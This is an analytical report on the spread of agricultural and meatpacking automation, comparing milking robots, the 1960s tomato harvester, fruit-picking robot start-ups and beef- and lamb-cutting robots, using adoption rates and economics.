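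Both calculations are rough, but they point to a ceiling of around 60%. A forecaster using the Dutch curve as a base rate for other farm robots should probably start from that ceiling rather than 100%. The growth rate may not carry over to other kinds of farming because it includes the effect of closures, and strawberry growers may not be going out of business at the same rate as Dutch dairy farmers.

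### What the industry expected in 2015

In January 2015 Dairy Global reported that several manufacturers expected robots to milk almost half of the herds in north-west Europe by 2025. René Meyer Johannsen, chief executive of the Danish manufacturer SAC, expected robots to milk half of the cattle there and 20–25% in North America. At the time, robots milked about a quarter of the cows in Denmark and the Netherlands, the leading countries.

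In July 2025 robots milked 31% of the recorded cows in Denmark. Their share had risen by about six points in ten years, but the forecast required a rise of 25. In the Netherlands only about a third of farms used them. If the share of Nordic farms with milking robots kept growing at the 2014–2020 rate, it reached about 47% by the end of 2025, which may have been close to the forecast. On the same assumption, robots milked only about 42% of Nordic cows. Britain, France and Germany were behind the leaders in 2015, so the forecast for the whole region was almost certainly too high.

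Going from a quarter to a half in ten years requires an r of 0.11. Denmark's r was about 0.03 for the decade, then 0.11 in the year to July 2026. If last year's rate continues, robots will milk half of Danish cows by about 2032. At the average rate since 2015, they will reach half in the mid-2040s.

The American part of the forecast was much further off. Robots collected 6% of US milk in 2021. In a 2024 survey of 556 farms in California and Wisconsin, the two largest dairy states, Peña-Lévano and colleagues found robots on 4.7% of farms. Another 14.8% were considering them, and 80.5% said they would not adopt them. High adoption in Canada could raise the North American average somewhat, but hardly to 20%.

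Two other predictions in the same article also failed. GEA's Harm Ypma thought robotic arms in ordinary parlours might overtake box robots within five to ten years. According to Booij, GEA's robotic carousel, a rotating platform with an arm at every stall, was running on 23 farms in 2018. McFadden and Raff estimate that fewer than ten American farms had a fully robotic carousel of any make in 2024. Meyer Johannsen expected the cost of buying and maintaining a robot to halve in ten years. But American farmers paid $150,000–200,000 per box between 2016 and 2021, and Peña-Lévano and colleagues now put the price at about $250,000.

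All of these forecasters sold milking equipment, which may explain part of the error. They also seem to have assumed that rising labour costs alone would keep adoption growing, and to have paid less attention to the growth in herd size that had already stalled adoption in Denmark.

### American farms and their profits

McFadden and Raff used the US Department of Agriculture's survey of dairy farms with at least ten cows, which asked about robots in 2016 and 2021. The robots' share of milk rose from 4% to 6% between those years, but they could not statistically distinguish the change from zero because few of the farms in the samples of 1,526 and 828 had robots.

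They were mainly interested in profit, which they measured as net returns per hundredweight (about 45 kg) of milk. Net returns are income from milk and cattle minus all costs, including machinery and the value of the family's unpaid work. On this strict measure, American dairying has made a profit in only three of the years since 2000, so for most farms a higher net return means a smaller loss.

Simple averages overstate the financial advantage of milking robots. Among farms with 50 to 149 cows, those with robots lost $3.89 per hundredweight and the others lost $13.57. But the farmers with robots also had an average net worth of $5.7 million against $3.4 million, their newest barns were about eight years newer, and they were more likely to have been to college. Adjusting for such differences, and for state and year, reduced the advantage to $1.00 per hundredweight, or 4% of the milk price.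 The p-value was 0.176, so an effect of this size could easily be due to chance.

They then used a model that also allows for unmeasured reasons, such as management skill, why some farmers both buy robots and earn more. Its estimate that box robots raise net returns by 13% is the study's main result and the first of its kind from a national American sample. However, the estimate depends on the model's assumptions about how farmers choose, and the simpler regression doesn't clearly confirm it. Some gain is likely, but the 13% figure is not precise enough to predict whether a particular farm would profit. That depends on the farm's break-even price, the most it could pay for a robot without being worse off than if it paid people to do the milking.

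Robots were most common on mid-sized farms in 2021, when 13% of farms with 150 to 499 cows had them, compared with 3% of larger farms and almost none with fewer than 50 cows. The USDA Economic Research Service's *Robotic milking gains ground, especially among midsized dairies* explains that the smallest farms rely on unpaid family labour, so a robot saves them time but very little cash. They also have too few cows to use a robot's full capacity.

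The largest farms already milk cheaply. On farms with more than 500 cows, paid labour cost nearly the same with robots ($2.36 per hundredweight) as without ($2.48). On farms with 150 to 499 cows, it cost $1.17 with robots and $2.10 without. A large farm would also have to replace a parlour that still works. At 65 cows per box, 1,300 cows need 20 boxes, which would cost about $5 million before any changes to the barn. Half of all American dairy cows were on farms with at least 1,300 cows in 2017, so robots can spread through mid-sized farms without milking much of the national herd.

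Large farms might still adopt robots if they cannot find workers. According to an accountant's comparison in Booij, robots on a Dutch farm with about 500 cows would pay if they saved at least 3,300 of the 8,333 hours a year that milking took. Dutch farmers with more than 200 cows were becoming interested mainly because they could not hire milkers. One farmer with 250 cows saved five hours of work a day and no longer had to get up at a quarter past four.

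### The share of milking hours

The earlier comparison with chatbots assumed that robots remove 80% of the milking hours on the farms that buy them, which was probably too high. A Lely manager cited in Booij put output at about 200 litres of milk per hour of labour in an ordinary parlour and 500 or more with robots. At those rates, robots remove about 60% of the hours, so the depth of use, d, is about 0.6. This may still be too high, because the figures come from a manufacturer.

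If d is 0.6 and the share of cows approximates the share of hours, robots now do about 20% of the milking work in Denmark. The same calculation with the share of milk instead of cows gives about 4% for the United States in 2021. By the rough estimate above from farmer surveys, software does 1.4% to 4.8% of farm desk work. Robotic manipulation is therefore well ahead of cognitive automation on Danish dairy farms, unless Danish farmers use software far more than farmers elsewhere. On American dairy farms, the two are about level.

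Milking robots had probably replaced more than 10% of Nordic milking hours by the end of 2014. They milked 27.8% of the cows by then, so this holds even if they saved only 40% of the work. Software has probably not yet taken over 10% of farm desk work, so at that share the gap in Nordic dairying is negative by at least twelve years, with robots ahead. The order could reverse at a share of 50%. If robots end up on 60% of farms and remove 60% of the milking hours there, they will level off at about 36% of the work, and software would be first to 50% if it ever got there.

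## Harvest machines, from the tomato harvester to picking robots

Farmers have been able to buy milking robots for more than thirty years, but the robots milk only a third of Danish cows. California's growers of processing tomatoes, the kind that go into cans and sauce, switched almost their whole crop from hand picking to machines between 1964 and 1968. The record of the companies building apple and strawberry robots gives much less reason than the tomato harvester does to expect hand picking to disappear within a few years of the first good machine.

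The tomato harvester cut, lifted and shook plants that people had picked by hand, so its history shows how fast farmers can give up hand work when conditions are right. It was not a robot, and its early versions had no sensors and harvested the whole crop at once.

### The tomato harvester

Workers used to pick processing tomatoes into wooden boxes that held about 50 pounds, according to Miyao and Hartsough (2010). They went through each field three to six times because the fruit ripened unevenly. A machine that cuts down the plant can harvest a field only once. In the 1940s Jack Hanna, a plant breeder at the University of California, Davis, began selecting vines that stop growing at a certain size, ripen most of their fruit at the same time and bear tomatoes tough enough for mechanical handling.

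*Mechanization and Mexican Labor in California Agriculture* (Runsten and LeVeen, 1981) gives the fullest account of what followed. In 1949 Hanna took his plants to the university's agricultural engineers, who designed a harvester but decided that the plant still had to change a great deal. Most of the work over the next ten years was breeding. Growers were in no hurry to mechanize, because the Bracero programme, which brought Mexican contract workers to American farms, gave them plenty of pickers at nearly constant wages. Their association gave Hanna small grants, such as $1,000 in 1956.

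In 1959 Congress began openly discussing an end to the programme. The association paid for a "crash program", and the engineers fielded a prototype that year. By 1961 the Blackwelder company was selling a harvester, according to The Henry Ford's *Contradictory Impacts*. Developing the machine took only about two years, but it followed a decade of breeding.

The machine cut the plants at soil level and lifted them into a shaker that separated the fruit from the vines. Twelve workers rode on it and threw out green tomatoes, damaged ones and clods of dirt, as Huffman (2012) describes in *The Status of Labor-saving Mechanization in U.S. Fruit and Vegetable Harvesting*. The Bracero programme ended after the 1964 season, though the government let in some Mexican workers for the 1965 harvest. Runsten and LeVeen give these yearly figures for California:

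| Year | Share of processing tomatoes harvested by machine | Weeks of harvest work per 100 tons |
|---|---|---|
| 1961 | 0.5% | 15.8 |
| 1962 | 1.3% | 12.5 |
| 1963 | 1.3% | 12.5 |
| 1964 | 3.5% | 12.6 |
| 1965 | 20% | 10.8 |
| 1966 | 70% | 9.2 |
| 1967 | 80% | 7.8 |
| 1968 | 92% | 6.0 |
| 1970 | 100% | 4.6 |

The diffusion lag was five years. A logistic curve through the 1964 and 1968 shares rises from 10% to 90% in three years. Its growth rate r is 1.4 a year, about sixteen times the rate for Dutch milking robots.

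The machine-harvested share passed half of the crop in 1966, sooner than the early data would have predicted. A logistic curve through the 1961 and 1963 shares reaches half in 1972, and one through the 1961 and 1964 shares reaches it in 1969. The logistic formula assumes a constant growth rate r, but the end of the Bracero programme changed r.

Braceros made up 80–90% of tomato pickers at the peak of the harvest in the programme's last years. By 1963 the industry was in a panic about losing them, according to UC Davis. Growers needed 30,000 to 50,000 workers for a short season and had no permanent organisation to recruit them. Tomato pickers' wages rose 26% between 1964 and 1965.

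Farmers switched to the harvester while the available tomatoes were still too soft and ripened too unevenly for it, and they lost a good part of their yield until breeders fixed this after 1970. The harvester still paid because it cut costs by $5.41 to $7.47 a ton when a ton sold for about $35.

The canners also had to agree to take machine-harvested fruit. They bought nearly all of the crop under contracts that specified the seed and the quality. To handle it, they had to rebuild their receiving stations for bulk bins and do more washing and sorting. At first some canners paid extra for machine-harvested fruit and others tried to pay less. Once the large firms accepted it, some bought harvesters and leased them to growers.

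The machine-harvested share of the crop also grew much faster than the number of machines. The Henry Ford counts 250 harvesters in 1965 and 512 in 1966, while the share rose from 20% to 70%. Based on Runsten and LeVeen's production figures, the average machine harvested about 2,000 tons in the first year and 4,300 in the second. Sales figures alone would not have shown that the tonnage per machine roughly doubled.

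As in Dutch dairying, some of the rise in the share must have come from farms dropping out. About 65% of the growers had fewer than 100 acres of tomatoes in 1964, and the first harvesters were designed to cover about 100 acres in a season. According to de la Peña (2013), small growers for whom tomatoes were a sideline gave up, and production moved from the area around Sacramento towards Fresno, where the land is flat and irrigation reliable. More than 1,450 machines were at work by 1968 (de la Peña, 2013).

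Harvest work per ton fell by 63% between 1964 and 1970. The depth of use, d, was therefore about 0.6, much the same as for milking robots, even though machines harvested the entire crop. Most of the remaining workers were sorting. In the mid-1970s manufacturers added electronic sorters that recognised ripe tomatoes by colour and blew the rest away with jets of air. Huffman estimates that harvesting took 5.3 hours of labour a ton in the 1950s and takes 0.4 hours with modern machines, a fall of 92%. Machines that cut and shook the plants took five years to spread, and automating the sorting of ripe fruit from green took another decade. A robot that picks fresh fruit has to identify the ripe fruit before it touches any.

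### Tractors, cotton pickers and automatic steering

Other farm machines spread far more slowly. The table shows the same kind of curve, with a ceiling of 100%, fitted to five of them. The tractor shares come from the agricultural census, and the cotton and steering shares come from USDA. The steering shares are approximate.

| Technology | First share | Later share | r | Years from 10% to 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
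| Tomato harvester (California processing crop) | 3.5% in 1964 | 92% in 1968 | 1.4 | 3 |
| Mechanical cotton harvester (US upland crop) | 8% in 1950 | 78% in 1964 | 0.26 | 17 |
| Automatic steering (US corn acreage) | 5% in 2001 | 58% in 2016 | 0.22 | 20 |
| Tractor (US farms) | 4% in 1920 | 47% in 1950 | 0.10 | 43 |
| Milking robot (Dutch dairy farms) | 23.5% in 2018 | 33.2% in 2023 | 0.09 | 50 |

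Tractors had to replace horses that farmers already owned and could feed from their own fields, and the two worked side by side for decades. Mechanical cotton picking was technically feasible in the 1920s, but it became practical only in the late 1940s, after breeders developed plants whose bolls open together and ginners learned to handle machine-picked cotton. Tomatoes also had to be bred to suit the machine, but cotton took more than five times as long to switch.

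Automatic steering is the most useful comparison for a forecaster because it needs no manipulation and farmers can add it to a tractor they already own. It still took about 20 years to spread. In *Is the crop robotics market maturing?* (Daily, 2026), farm technology investor Michael Rose calls navigation in tractors and combines "fully deployed, fully commercialized". Francis (2025) says in *Robots for agriculture* that one reason guided tractors have spread further than robots is that they fit into existing work and reduce labour without replacing it.

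In vineyards and orchards, unlike in open fields, leaves can block satellite signals and make satellite steering unreliable. The technology company Hexagon plans to sell a camera-based steering system for these crops in 2027, according to *Hexagon targets satellite blind spots with vision-based vineyard steering* (Morrison, 2026). The farms with the most hand picking are therefore behind in automating even the easier task of driving down the row.

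Farm machinery ordinarily takes about 17 to 50 years to go from 10% to 90% adoption, and the tomato harvester is an outlier. Going by that range, a good apple-picking robot would take decades to spread through orchards even if it went on sale tomorrow.

### Abundant Robotics

Selective harvesting means picking only the ripe items, one by one, without damaging the plant or the remaining items. Engineers were testing camera-guided apple pickers in the laboratory in the 1970s. The first company that seemed close to selling one was Abundant Robotics, which split off from the research institute SRI International in 2016. It raised $2 million that year and $10 million in May 2017 (Crowe, 2021, *Abundant Robotics shuts down fruit harvesting business*).

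Abundant's machine found apples with cameras and sucked them off the tree through a vacuum tube. The company planned to own and operate the robots and charge growers for picking, rather than sell the machines. It would move them between hemispheres to get two 90-day seasons a year instead of one. It ran small commercial trials in the United States and with T&G Global, one of New Zealand's largest apple growers. It claimed possible business worth more than $100 million and expected positive cash flow as early as the second quarter of 2024, but it put its patents and machines up for sale on 29 June 2021.

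People connected with the company gave different reasons for its closure. The liquidation memo cited a lack of "market traction" during the pandemic. *Abundant Robotics closes shop* (Courtney, 2021) reports that the chief executive, Dan Steere, said Abundant could not raise enough to continue development and launch a production machine. Curt Salisbury, a co-founder who had since moved to Amazon, gave more detail in a talk to Washington fruit growers that December, according to the trade magazine Good Fruit Grower. He said investors wanted Abundant to charge $20 per bin of apples and keep half as margin, so it had to pick a bin for $10. The machine was too expensive for that, broke down too often in the field and took 66 minutes to fill a bin. Investors also wanted to see it pick thousands of bins, but there was only one machine.

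Salisbury's account is the most informative, since it explains why investors lost interest and he no longer had a company to protect. The robot took 66 minutes to fill a bin of roughly 2,000 apples, or about one apple every two seconds, as Abundant had advertised. But even running day and night through both seasons without a fault, one machine would have picked about 3,900 bins a year and earned $79,000, too little to keep investors interested.

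The $20 price was a choice, however, meant to win the market quickly, as venture investors want. Avi Kahani, who ran the rival Fresh Fruit Robotics, told the magazine that growers were paying much more than $20 for hand picking. A company with patient owners might have charged more and improved the machine over ten or fifteen years. Lely was an established machinery maker when it developed its milking robot, so sales of other equipment could support it through the years when the robot missed teats and farmers were angry.

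### advanced.farm

At least four other companies planned to have apple harvesters in Washington orchards in autumn 2022. The Israeli company Tevel used tethered flying robots with small picking arms. It had tested whether they bruised fruit in an Italian orchard, and it wanted each robot to pick as fast as one worker. Fresh Fruit Robotics expected its machine to pick several bins an hour. The Australian company Ripe Robotics had a vacuum harvester.

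The fourth was advanced.farm, a Californian company that already had a strawberry harvester. It bought Abundant's machine because its investors urged it to, but did not intend to revive it. Its staff asked the growers who had worked with Abundant what had gone wrong, and concluded, among other things, that a robot has to fit the industry's system for moving bins. The Washington Tree Fruit Research Commission, which funds research with growers' money, helped pay for advanced.farm's development work.

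In spring 2025 advanced.farm laid off its team and cancelled its plans for that year's harvest. Its founder, Kyle Cobb, told Good Fruit Grower that the company needed $5 million to $10 million over two more seasons to become commercially viable. Venture capital had become scarce, and apple growers were also in a downturn, partly because of labour costs, so those who most needed a robot were least able to afford one. Members of the commission called the closure devastating and said that the machine had been close to what growers needed.

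One average-sized agricultural technology deal would have covered advanced.farm's needs. Investors put $6.6 billion into the sector in 2025 through 805 deals, an average of $8.2 million, according to AgNavigator's *4 trends reshaping agtech* (2026). The number of deals had fallen by 24% in a year, but investors still had money and preferred to put it elsewhere.

This can mean that investors were short-sighted or that they doubted the estimate. There is some reason to doubt it, since Cobb was looking for funding at the time and the people who called the machine close had supported it. Salisbury had also said that Abundant's problem turned out to be much harder than its founders expected. A forecaster should probably treat "two more seasons" as the optimistic end of a range, like Vicon's and Gascoigne Melotte's hope of selling milking robots by 1990.

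### Buyouts, survivors and the base rate

Larger companies absorbed several robot makers. The greenhouse grower AppHarvest bought Root AI, which was developing a picker for tomatoes, peppers and cucumbers, for $60 million in April 2021, and went bankrupt in 2023. The strawberry grower Oishii absorbed Tortuga AgTech, which made strawberry pickers. A grower that owns its robot supplier has less reason to sell the machines to competitors, so this kind of buyout can save a robot but keep it from reaching other farms.

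Companies that make other kinds of farm robots have also been sold. The vegetable company Taylor Farms bought FarmWise, a maker of weeding robots that had run into financial trouble, and Yamaha bought Robotics Plus, which makes apple-packing machines and orchard vehicles. In 2025 Deere took full ownership of the sprayer company GUSS, and Bonsai Robotics bought the carrier maker Farm-ng, according to Western Growers' *2025* (2026).

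The Mixing Bowl, a consulting firm, listed nearly 250 crop-robot companies in 2022 and over 330 in 2024. Its 2026 list has 400, of which 36% are new, and 20% of companies left the market between 2024 and 2026, Daily reports.

If 20% of companies exit every two years and a picking robot takes twelve years to develop, as Lely's milking robot did, a company has a 0.8⁶ = 26% chance of lasting long enough to finish one. The true figure could be higher, because some exits may be buyouts and older companies may be less likely to fail. *What happened to 81 agri-tech start-ups?* (Morrison, 2026) found that 55 of the 81 start-ups presented by a British conference over twelve years were still active or had been bought. But those start-ups covered every kind of farm technology, and staying active is much easier than selling a machine year after year.

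Investment and sales have mostly gone to robots that don't pick. The Mixing Bowl's *The Expanding 2024 Crop Robotics Landscape, Navigating To Commercialization* (2024) lists sixteen funding rounds since the previous edition, worth about $540 million in total, and none went to a maker of fruit-picking robots. It also names eight companies, makers of sprayers, weeders, tractors and carriers, that appear to have sold more than a thousand machines between them. Some of these jobs are easier than picking, because a weeding robot can get a missed weed next time and a self-driving cart doesn't touch the crop.

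### Where picking robots stand at the end of 2026

Monterey County NOW's *Crop robotics is growing fast* reports that the more than 400 companies in the latest survey have high turnover and that the difficulty of harvesting is one of the things holding the sector back. Most of the evidence on individual picking robots comes from their makers' announcements.

Greenhouses should be the easiest place to start using picking robots. Tomato and cucumber plants hang in straight rows, there is no rain or mud, and the fruit ripens for much of the year, so a robot is idle less often than in an orchard. In 2021 Root AI's picker could recognise more than 50 varieties of tomato, but AppHarvest's bankruptcy ended that route to market. In 2024 the Japanese manufacturer Denso and its Dutch subsidiary Certhon began taking orders in Europe for a robot that cuts whole bunches of cherry tomatoes. If growers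 keep ordering it, greenhouse tomatoes may be the first fresh crop in which the development lag has ended.

The Israeli start-up DailyRobotics planned to start using its first robots for open-field strawberries with a Californian customer in April 2026, according to AgFunderNews' *DailyRobotics enters strawberry harvesting race*. Its machine reaches under the leaves with a camera on the arm, grades each berry and packs it into the box that goes to the shop. The company was founded in 2023 and had taken no venture capital, so it avoids the deadlines that Abundant faced. It says the robot picks two to three times as fast as a person, but only independent field tests can show whether this is true. The article names seven other strawberry-robot companies, and most of the industry was still running trials. One of the seven, Agrobot, was among the first to develop a strawberry picker, and Francis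 found that its commercial use was still limited in 2025.

The newest apple machine comes from AgriDynamics Robotics, which uses technology developed at Michigan State University. It "could soon be available", according to AG Information Network of the West's *Agridynamics Robotics*, but Clarridge (2026), in *Washington's next apple pickers could be robots with vacuum-powered fingers*, calls it a prototype. Each arm has a soft vacuum gripper and takes three to four seconds per apple. Two arms would pick about as fast as Abundant's machine did, so commercial success depends on how many arms AgriDynamics can fit on one vehicle, and how cheaply.

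AgriDynamics plans to refine the machine at a new test site in Washington's Yakima Valley, which the company Reservoir Farms will open in spring 2027. The site removes an obstacle, because a grower who tries a new machine puts a crop at risk. But the process is still slow. The Mixing Bowl notes that a sale usually takes a trial on the buyer's own land, sometimes over several seasons, and Ines Hanrahan, who directs the research commission, told Clarridge that Washington growers won't invest in a robot before it has been tested locally. The first apple harvest after the site opens is in autumn 2027, so a cautious grower could buy the machine for the 2028 season at the earliest, whereas Abundant had expected to be making money by 2024.

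### Why tomatoes were fast

The end of the Bracero programme is a natural experiment because it took workers from many crops at once. It made growers want machines, but it did not produce machines for crops that had none. Tomato growers bought machines, and sugar-beet growers, who had already mechanised their harvest, mechanised other tasks too. Runsten and LeVeen recount that lettuce and lemon growers reorganised their crews so that fewer people did more work, strawberry growers turned to sharecropping, and white asparagus disappeared from California. Other growers replaced hand-carried boxes with 1,000-pound bins and forklifts, according to the Center for Immigration Studies (2024), which campaigns for lower immigration. Another of the Center's papers reports that harvest hours per acre across all horticultural crops had fallen by only 20% by 1976.

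Huffman's examples suggest what makes a crop suitable:

| Crop | Can buyers use damaged fruit? | Does one pass harvest the crop without harming the next? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Processing tomatoes | Yes | Yes, the plant is finished anyway | Machines took over in the 1960s |
| Tart cherries for processing | Yes | Yes, the fruit shakes off easily | Machines harvest a large share in Michigan |
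| Florida oranges for juice | Yes | No, the fruit holds on and shaking hurts the trees | Machines peaked at about 7% of acreage in 2008/09 |
| Fresh iceberg lettuce | No | Hand crews cut each head | Conveyors help, but people still cut |
| Fresh strawberries | No | No, the berries ripen unevenly | People pick by hand |

Oranges show that tolerance of damaged fruit is not enough for machine harvesting if the plant has to survive. Juice factories can use bruised oranges, but ripe oranges cling to the branch, and late-season Valencia trees carry next year's young fruit alongside the ripe crop. Researchers in Florida tried to solve this with a chemical that loosens only ripe fruit, but regulators had not approved it by 2012. Then a disease, citrus greening, weakened the trees, and growers became even less willing to shake them.

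A plant's lifespan also limits how quickly growers can replace it with a better variety. Tomato growers sow every year, so a new variety could cover California within a few seasons. Apple orchards stand for decades. Growers have been replanting with shorter, trellised trees that are easier for people and machines to reach, but the old orchards come out only gradually. California's strawberry growers replant every year and could adopt a robot-friendly variety almost as fast as the tomato growers did. But they can't easily copy the tomato growers' single harvest, because shops want fresh berries for months.

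Machines harvested an estimated 75% of American vegetables and melons and 55% of fruit in 2000, so the crops that people still pick are the ones that engineers have failed to mechanize in sixty years of trying. This is a strong reason not to use the tomato harvester as the base rate for picking robots. Huffman expected harvesters for sweet cherries and fresh berries to advance rapidly if labour suddenly became expensive or scarce. In October 2026 the founder of Reservoir Farms still ranked tree fruit and blueberries among the hardest crops in the world to automate.

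Growers have also not faced a recent labour shock like the end of the Bracero programme in 1964. Runsten and LeVeen argue that Californian growers turned to machines only when they could no longer control the supply of cheap labour. The H-2A visa now fills much of the Bracero programme's role, and a government could end it just as abruptly. If that happened before anyone had a reliable picking robot, the likelier result would be fewer strawberries and apples grown in the United States, as happened with white asparagus. If it happened a few years after a good robot came on the market, growers might adopt the robot as quickly as they adopted the tomato harvester.

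## Robots in meatpacking plants

Robots do only some of the cutting in meatpacking plants, even though these plants should suit them much better than orchards do. The plants are indoors and run all year, and an overhead chain carries each carcass to the person who cuts it. These structured surroundings have not been enough for robots to take over meat cutting as early as they took over milking. Robots cut lamb carcasses into sections in Australia and New Zealand, and machines strip the bone out of hams, but people with knives still separate beef from the bone. American plants use slightly more labour than they did in 2017.

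### From carcass to packed cut

Workers and machines first kill the animal and dress the carcass, which means removing the hide or feathers and the organs. After chilling the carcass, they divide it into large sections called primals, such as the shoulder and the loin. With beef and pork, they often scribe the carcass first, sawing through the bone along the lines where the sections will separate but not through the meat. They then cut the meat off the bone, which is called boning, trim the fat, and pack the cuts into trays or boxes.

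| Step | Poultry | Pork | Lamb | Beef |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slaughter and dressing | Mostly machines | People, with robots for some cuts | People, with a few robots | People with powered tools |
| Dividing into sections | Mostly machines | Robots in some plants | Robots in some plants | People, with scribing robots in a few plants |
| Boning | Machines and people | Machines for some hams, people for most of the rest | Mostly people | People |
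| Trimming | People and water jets | People, some water jets | People | People, some water jets |
| Packing | People, with robots in some plants | People, with robots in some plants | People, with robots in some plants | People, with robots in some plants |

Pellegrini reported in *Automation in meatpacking plants* (2016) that chickens suit machines better than cattle do because they are small, fairly uniform and processed in huge numbers. Khodabandehloo's *Achieving robotic meat cutting* (2022) reviews four decades of meat robots, many of them the author's own projects. One robot cuts chicken breast away from the wishbone on a line that moves 32 birds a minute. A worker still has to set each front half on a cone facing the robot, and others pull off and trim the fillets afterwards. The robot follows the bone more consistently than people do, which was worth about 3 cents a bird, or $830,000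 a year at a plant with four such lines.

The Japanese company Mayekawa sells a ham-boning line that locates the bones by X-ray. It processes 500 hams an hour with 10 workers, down from 20, according to company figures in Vision Systems Design's *Vision-Guided Robots Find a Role in Food Production*. If the figures are right, the depth of use, d, is 0.5 for this one job, close to the 0.6 for milking robots.

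### An X-ray-guided lamb line

The most mature system for red meat comes from the New Zealand company Scott Technology, which developed it with Meat & Livestock Australia (MLA), an industry research and marketing body. Scott Automation's *Automated Boning Room* lists six machines that together process 10 carcasses a minute. The maker's *X-Ray Primal System*, a 2011 article by Hardin and a project report by Starling (2014), *JBS Fully Automated X-Ray Lamb Middle System*, explain how they work:

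1. A chilled carcass comes in on the chain and an X-ray machine scans it. The system turns the carcass slightly to get a larger view of the ribs on the right side.
2. Software finds the bones in the image and builds a three-dimensional map of them.
3. A controller works out the height and angle of each cut. At the shoulder, the blade has to pass between two ribs that are only about 10 mm apart, so it can miss the middle of the gap by no more than 5 mm.
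4. Two rotating circular blades cut the carcass into the forequarter, the middle and the hind legs.
5. Separate machines divide these sections further, and the last one takes the knuckle tip off the hind leg.

None of these steps separates meat from bone. Despite the name "boning room", Scott's system produces bone-in cuts, and lamb suits it because people mostly eat lamb on the bone. Australian plants turned less than 10% of their lamb into boneless cuts in the mid-2000s, according to *Towards automated boning* (2006), a case study from CSIRO, Australia's national research agency.

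Even this easier job took nearly a year to get right at the JBS plant in Bordertown, South Australia. Scott installed the X-ray machine and the first cutter in July 2013, and too many cuts were inaccurate. The system is designed for lambs whose left and right ribs hang level. When staff measured 30 carcasses in the chiller, the two sides were more than 5 mm out of line in 57% of them and more than 10 mm out in 20%. Part of the cause was that carcasses stiffened unevenly on metal hooks, so JBS switched to plastic ones. Staff also looked at the machine that pulls off the hide and at how the chillers were stacked. Then at least ten blades broke, at $5,000 each, because the plant's cleaning chemicals had pitted the steel. JBS accepted the whole line in late June 2014, and an independent evaluation found larger gains than Scott and JBS had predicted.

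The maker's brochure gives a payback time of 16 months for a plant that cuts 750,000 carcasses a year. If savings are proportional to volume, a plant that cuts 250,000 would need four years, so the line mainly suits large plants. ANZCO, a New Zealand meat company, spent NZ$10 million on a line for its Rangitikei plant, which can process a million animals a year. Scott Automation says the plant moved its bandsaw operators to other jobs and employs around 400 people. The NZ Herald reported that Thomas Foods International, one of Australia's largest processors, placed an order of about the same size. Khodabandehloo writes that a similar lamb system pays for itself within 18 months, but that lack of floor space and plants' limited capacity to manage the change have been the main obstacles to adopting it.

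### Why people still bone beef

Sides of beef vary much more than lambs. Jonathan Cook of the Australian robot maker Intelligent Robotics told *Slaughterhouse Flash Drive* that an 800-pound side can come down the line right after a 160-pound one (Imbornone, 2026).

Meat moves when a blade pushes on it, even if cameras have measured its size. To bone a forequarter, a butcher holds the meat at several points, pulls it away from the bone and adjusts the knife as the joint opens. The bone is curved and the knife is flat, so the butcher follows the surface partly by feel. Khodabandehloo judged in 2022 that this was beyond any robot, including those in research laboratories. One Australian project for lamb forequarters used force sensors to keep the knife against the ribs, but it was still in development.

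Robots have difficulty with soft objects, and in a meat plant an inaccurate cut is also expensive. By Khodabandehloo's figures, a worker costs $50,000 a year for about 1,800 hours, or 46 cents a minute. One millimetre of fat across a beef striploin, the cut that becomes strip steaks, is worth 35 cents wholesale. A robot that saves a minute of work but trims a millimetre less accurately loses most of the saving.

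Plants also wash down their equipment every day, so a robot needs sealed joints and materials that resist water and chemicals. A good robotic arm cost about $25,000 in 2016, according to an engineer interviewed by Pellegrini, but that arm was not rated for food.

The largest attempt to automate beef boning began in Australia in 2018. Meat & Livestock Australia (MLA) committed A$32.4 million over five years, according to Euromeat News' *MLA to support beef boning automation R&D project*. MLA's earlier *Feasibility Review* had estimated that an X-ray-guided system would pay for itself in about 12 months. The meat company Teys invited automation firms around the world to bid, but only Scott Technology responded. It signed an A$18 million contract in November 2021, according to Kennedy's *Scott Technology signs $18.9m deal for world-first automated beef-boning system* (2021). The system was supposed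 to process 400 sides an hour.

By February 2023 Teys had decided to stop leading the programme. *Leap4Beef* (Taylor, Johnston and colleagues, 2023) describes what went wrong. Scott planned to cut along the spine with a bandsaw guided by a CT scan, a three-dimensional X-ray. But a cow's spine is stiff, curved and twisted, so the engineers had to straighten and clamp it first, and the clamps spoiled the scan. The middle of the carcass, including the loin, held 84% of the expected benefit. The saw could reach it only after other machines had removed the leg, shoulder and brisket, so the most valuable cuts came last in the development plan.

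Taylor and colleagues mostly blame the contract, because its fixed deadlines made Scott commit to one scanning method before testing others. They consider the technical problems surmountable, though they had some reason to favour that view because their team came from Teys and the consultancy that designed the development process. In a smaller follow-up in 2024, Scott tested a robot at JBS's Brooklyn plant in Melbourne that saws the backbone off a striploin. Workers loaded each piece by hand, and the robot still cut less accurately than people (McCrorie and Maunsell, 2024, *LEAP 4 Beef Automated Cutting Systems*). If a later version cut 2 mm more accurately than people, it would earn A$1.44 per striploin, or A$2.89 per animal. That is a tenth of the A$29 per animal at the low end of the benefits promised for the whole programme.

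Scribing has gone much better. At Kilcoy in Queensland, two robots from Intelligent Robotics make four scribing cuts on each side of beef at line speed. *KPC Scribing Project* (Ali, 2025) reports accuracy within 1.5 mm on average, against a target of 5 mm, and more than 96% uptime. The system had processed over a million head by 2025, according to the developer's slides in AMPC's *Pushing the Boundaries of Beef Scribing Technology*. Beef Central reports that a second system is on trial at Cootamundra in New South Wales. The robots saw bone along a line that cameras can locate, on a chilled side that hardly bends. People still do the boning afterwards, though Cook hopes to start automating smaller cuts within about two years.

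### Robots under human control

Remote control can show whether the problem lies in a robot's software or in its arm and sense of touch. If a skilled person steers the robot and it still can't do the job, better AI alone won't be enough. In 2020, the Australian Meat Processor Corporation (AMPC), which processors fund through a levy, asked for remote-controlled "shadow robots". According to AMPC, one team planned to start with deboning but found it too complex and switched to meat inspection, where the operator only has to point a camera. AMPC concluded that the team's force-feedback controller, which lets the operator feel resistance, would have to improve significantly before plants could use it.

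*Shadow robotics* (FitzPatrick, Webster and Eatwell, 2024) describes another trial, in which the robot had an easier job. In late 2023 the company Mimeo put a robot beside a conveyor in a lamb boning room. The pieces of meat arrived one at a time, and the robot only had to pick them up and drop them into a chute. An operator, sometimes in another country, chose each piece by clicking on it in a live video. The robot succeeded 79% of the time, not counting the operators' errors, and averaged 11.6 successful picks a minute, compared with 30 in the workshop. Some pieces slipped out of its grip until the engineers put the fingertips of gloves on its fingers. The team had also planned to cut lamb hocks, but gave up during installation because the risk to production was too great.

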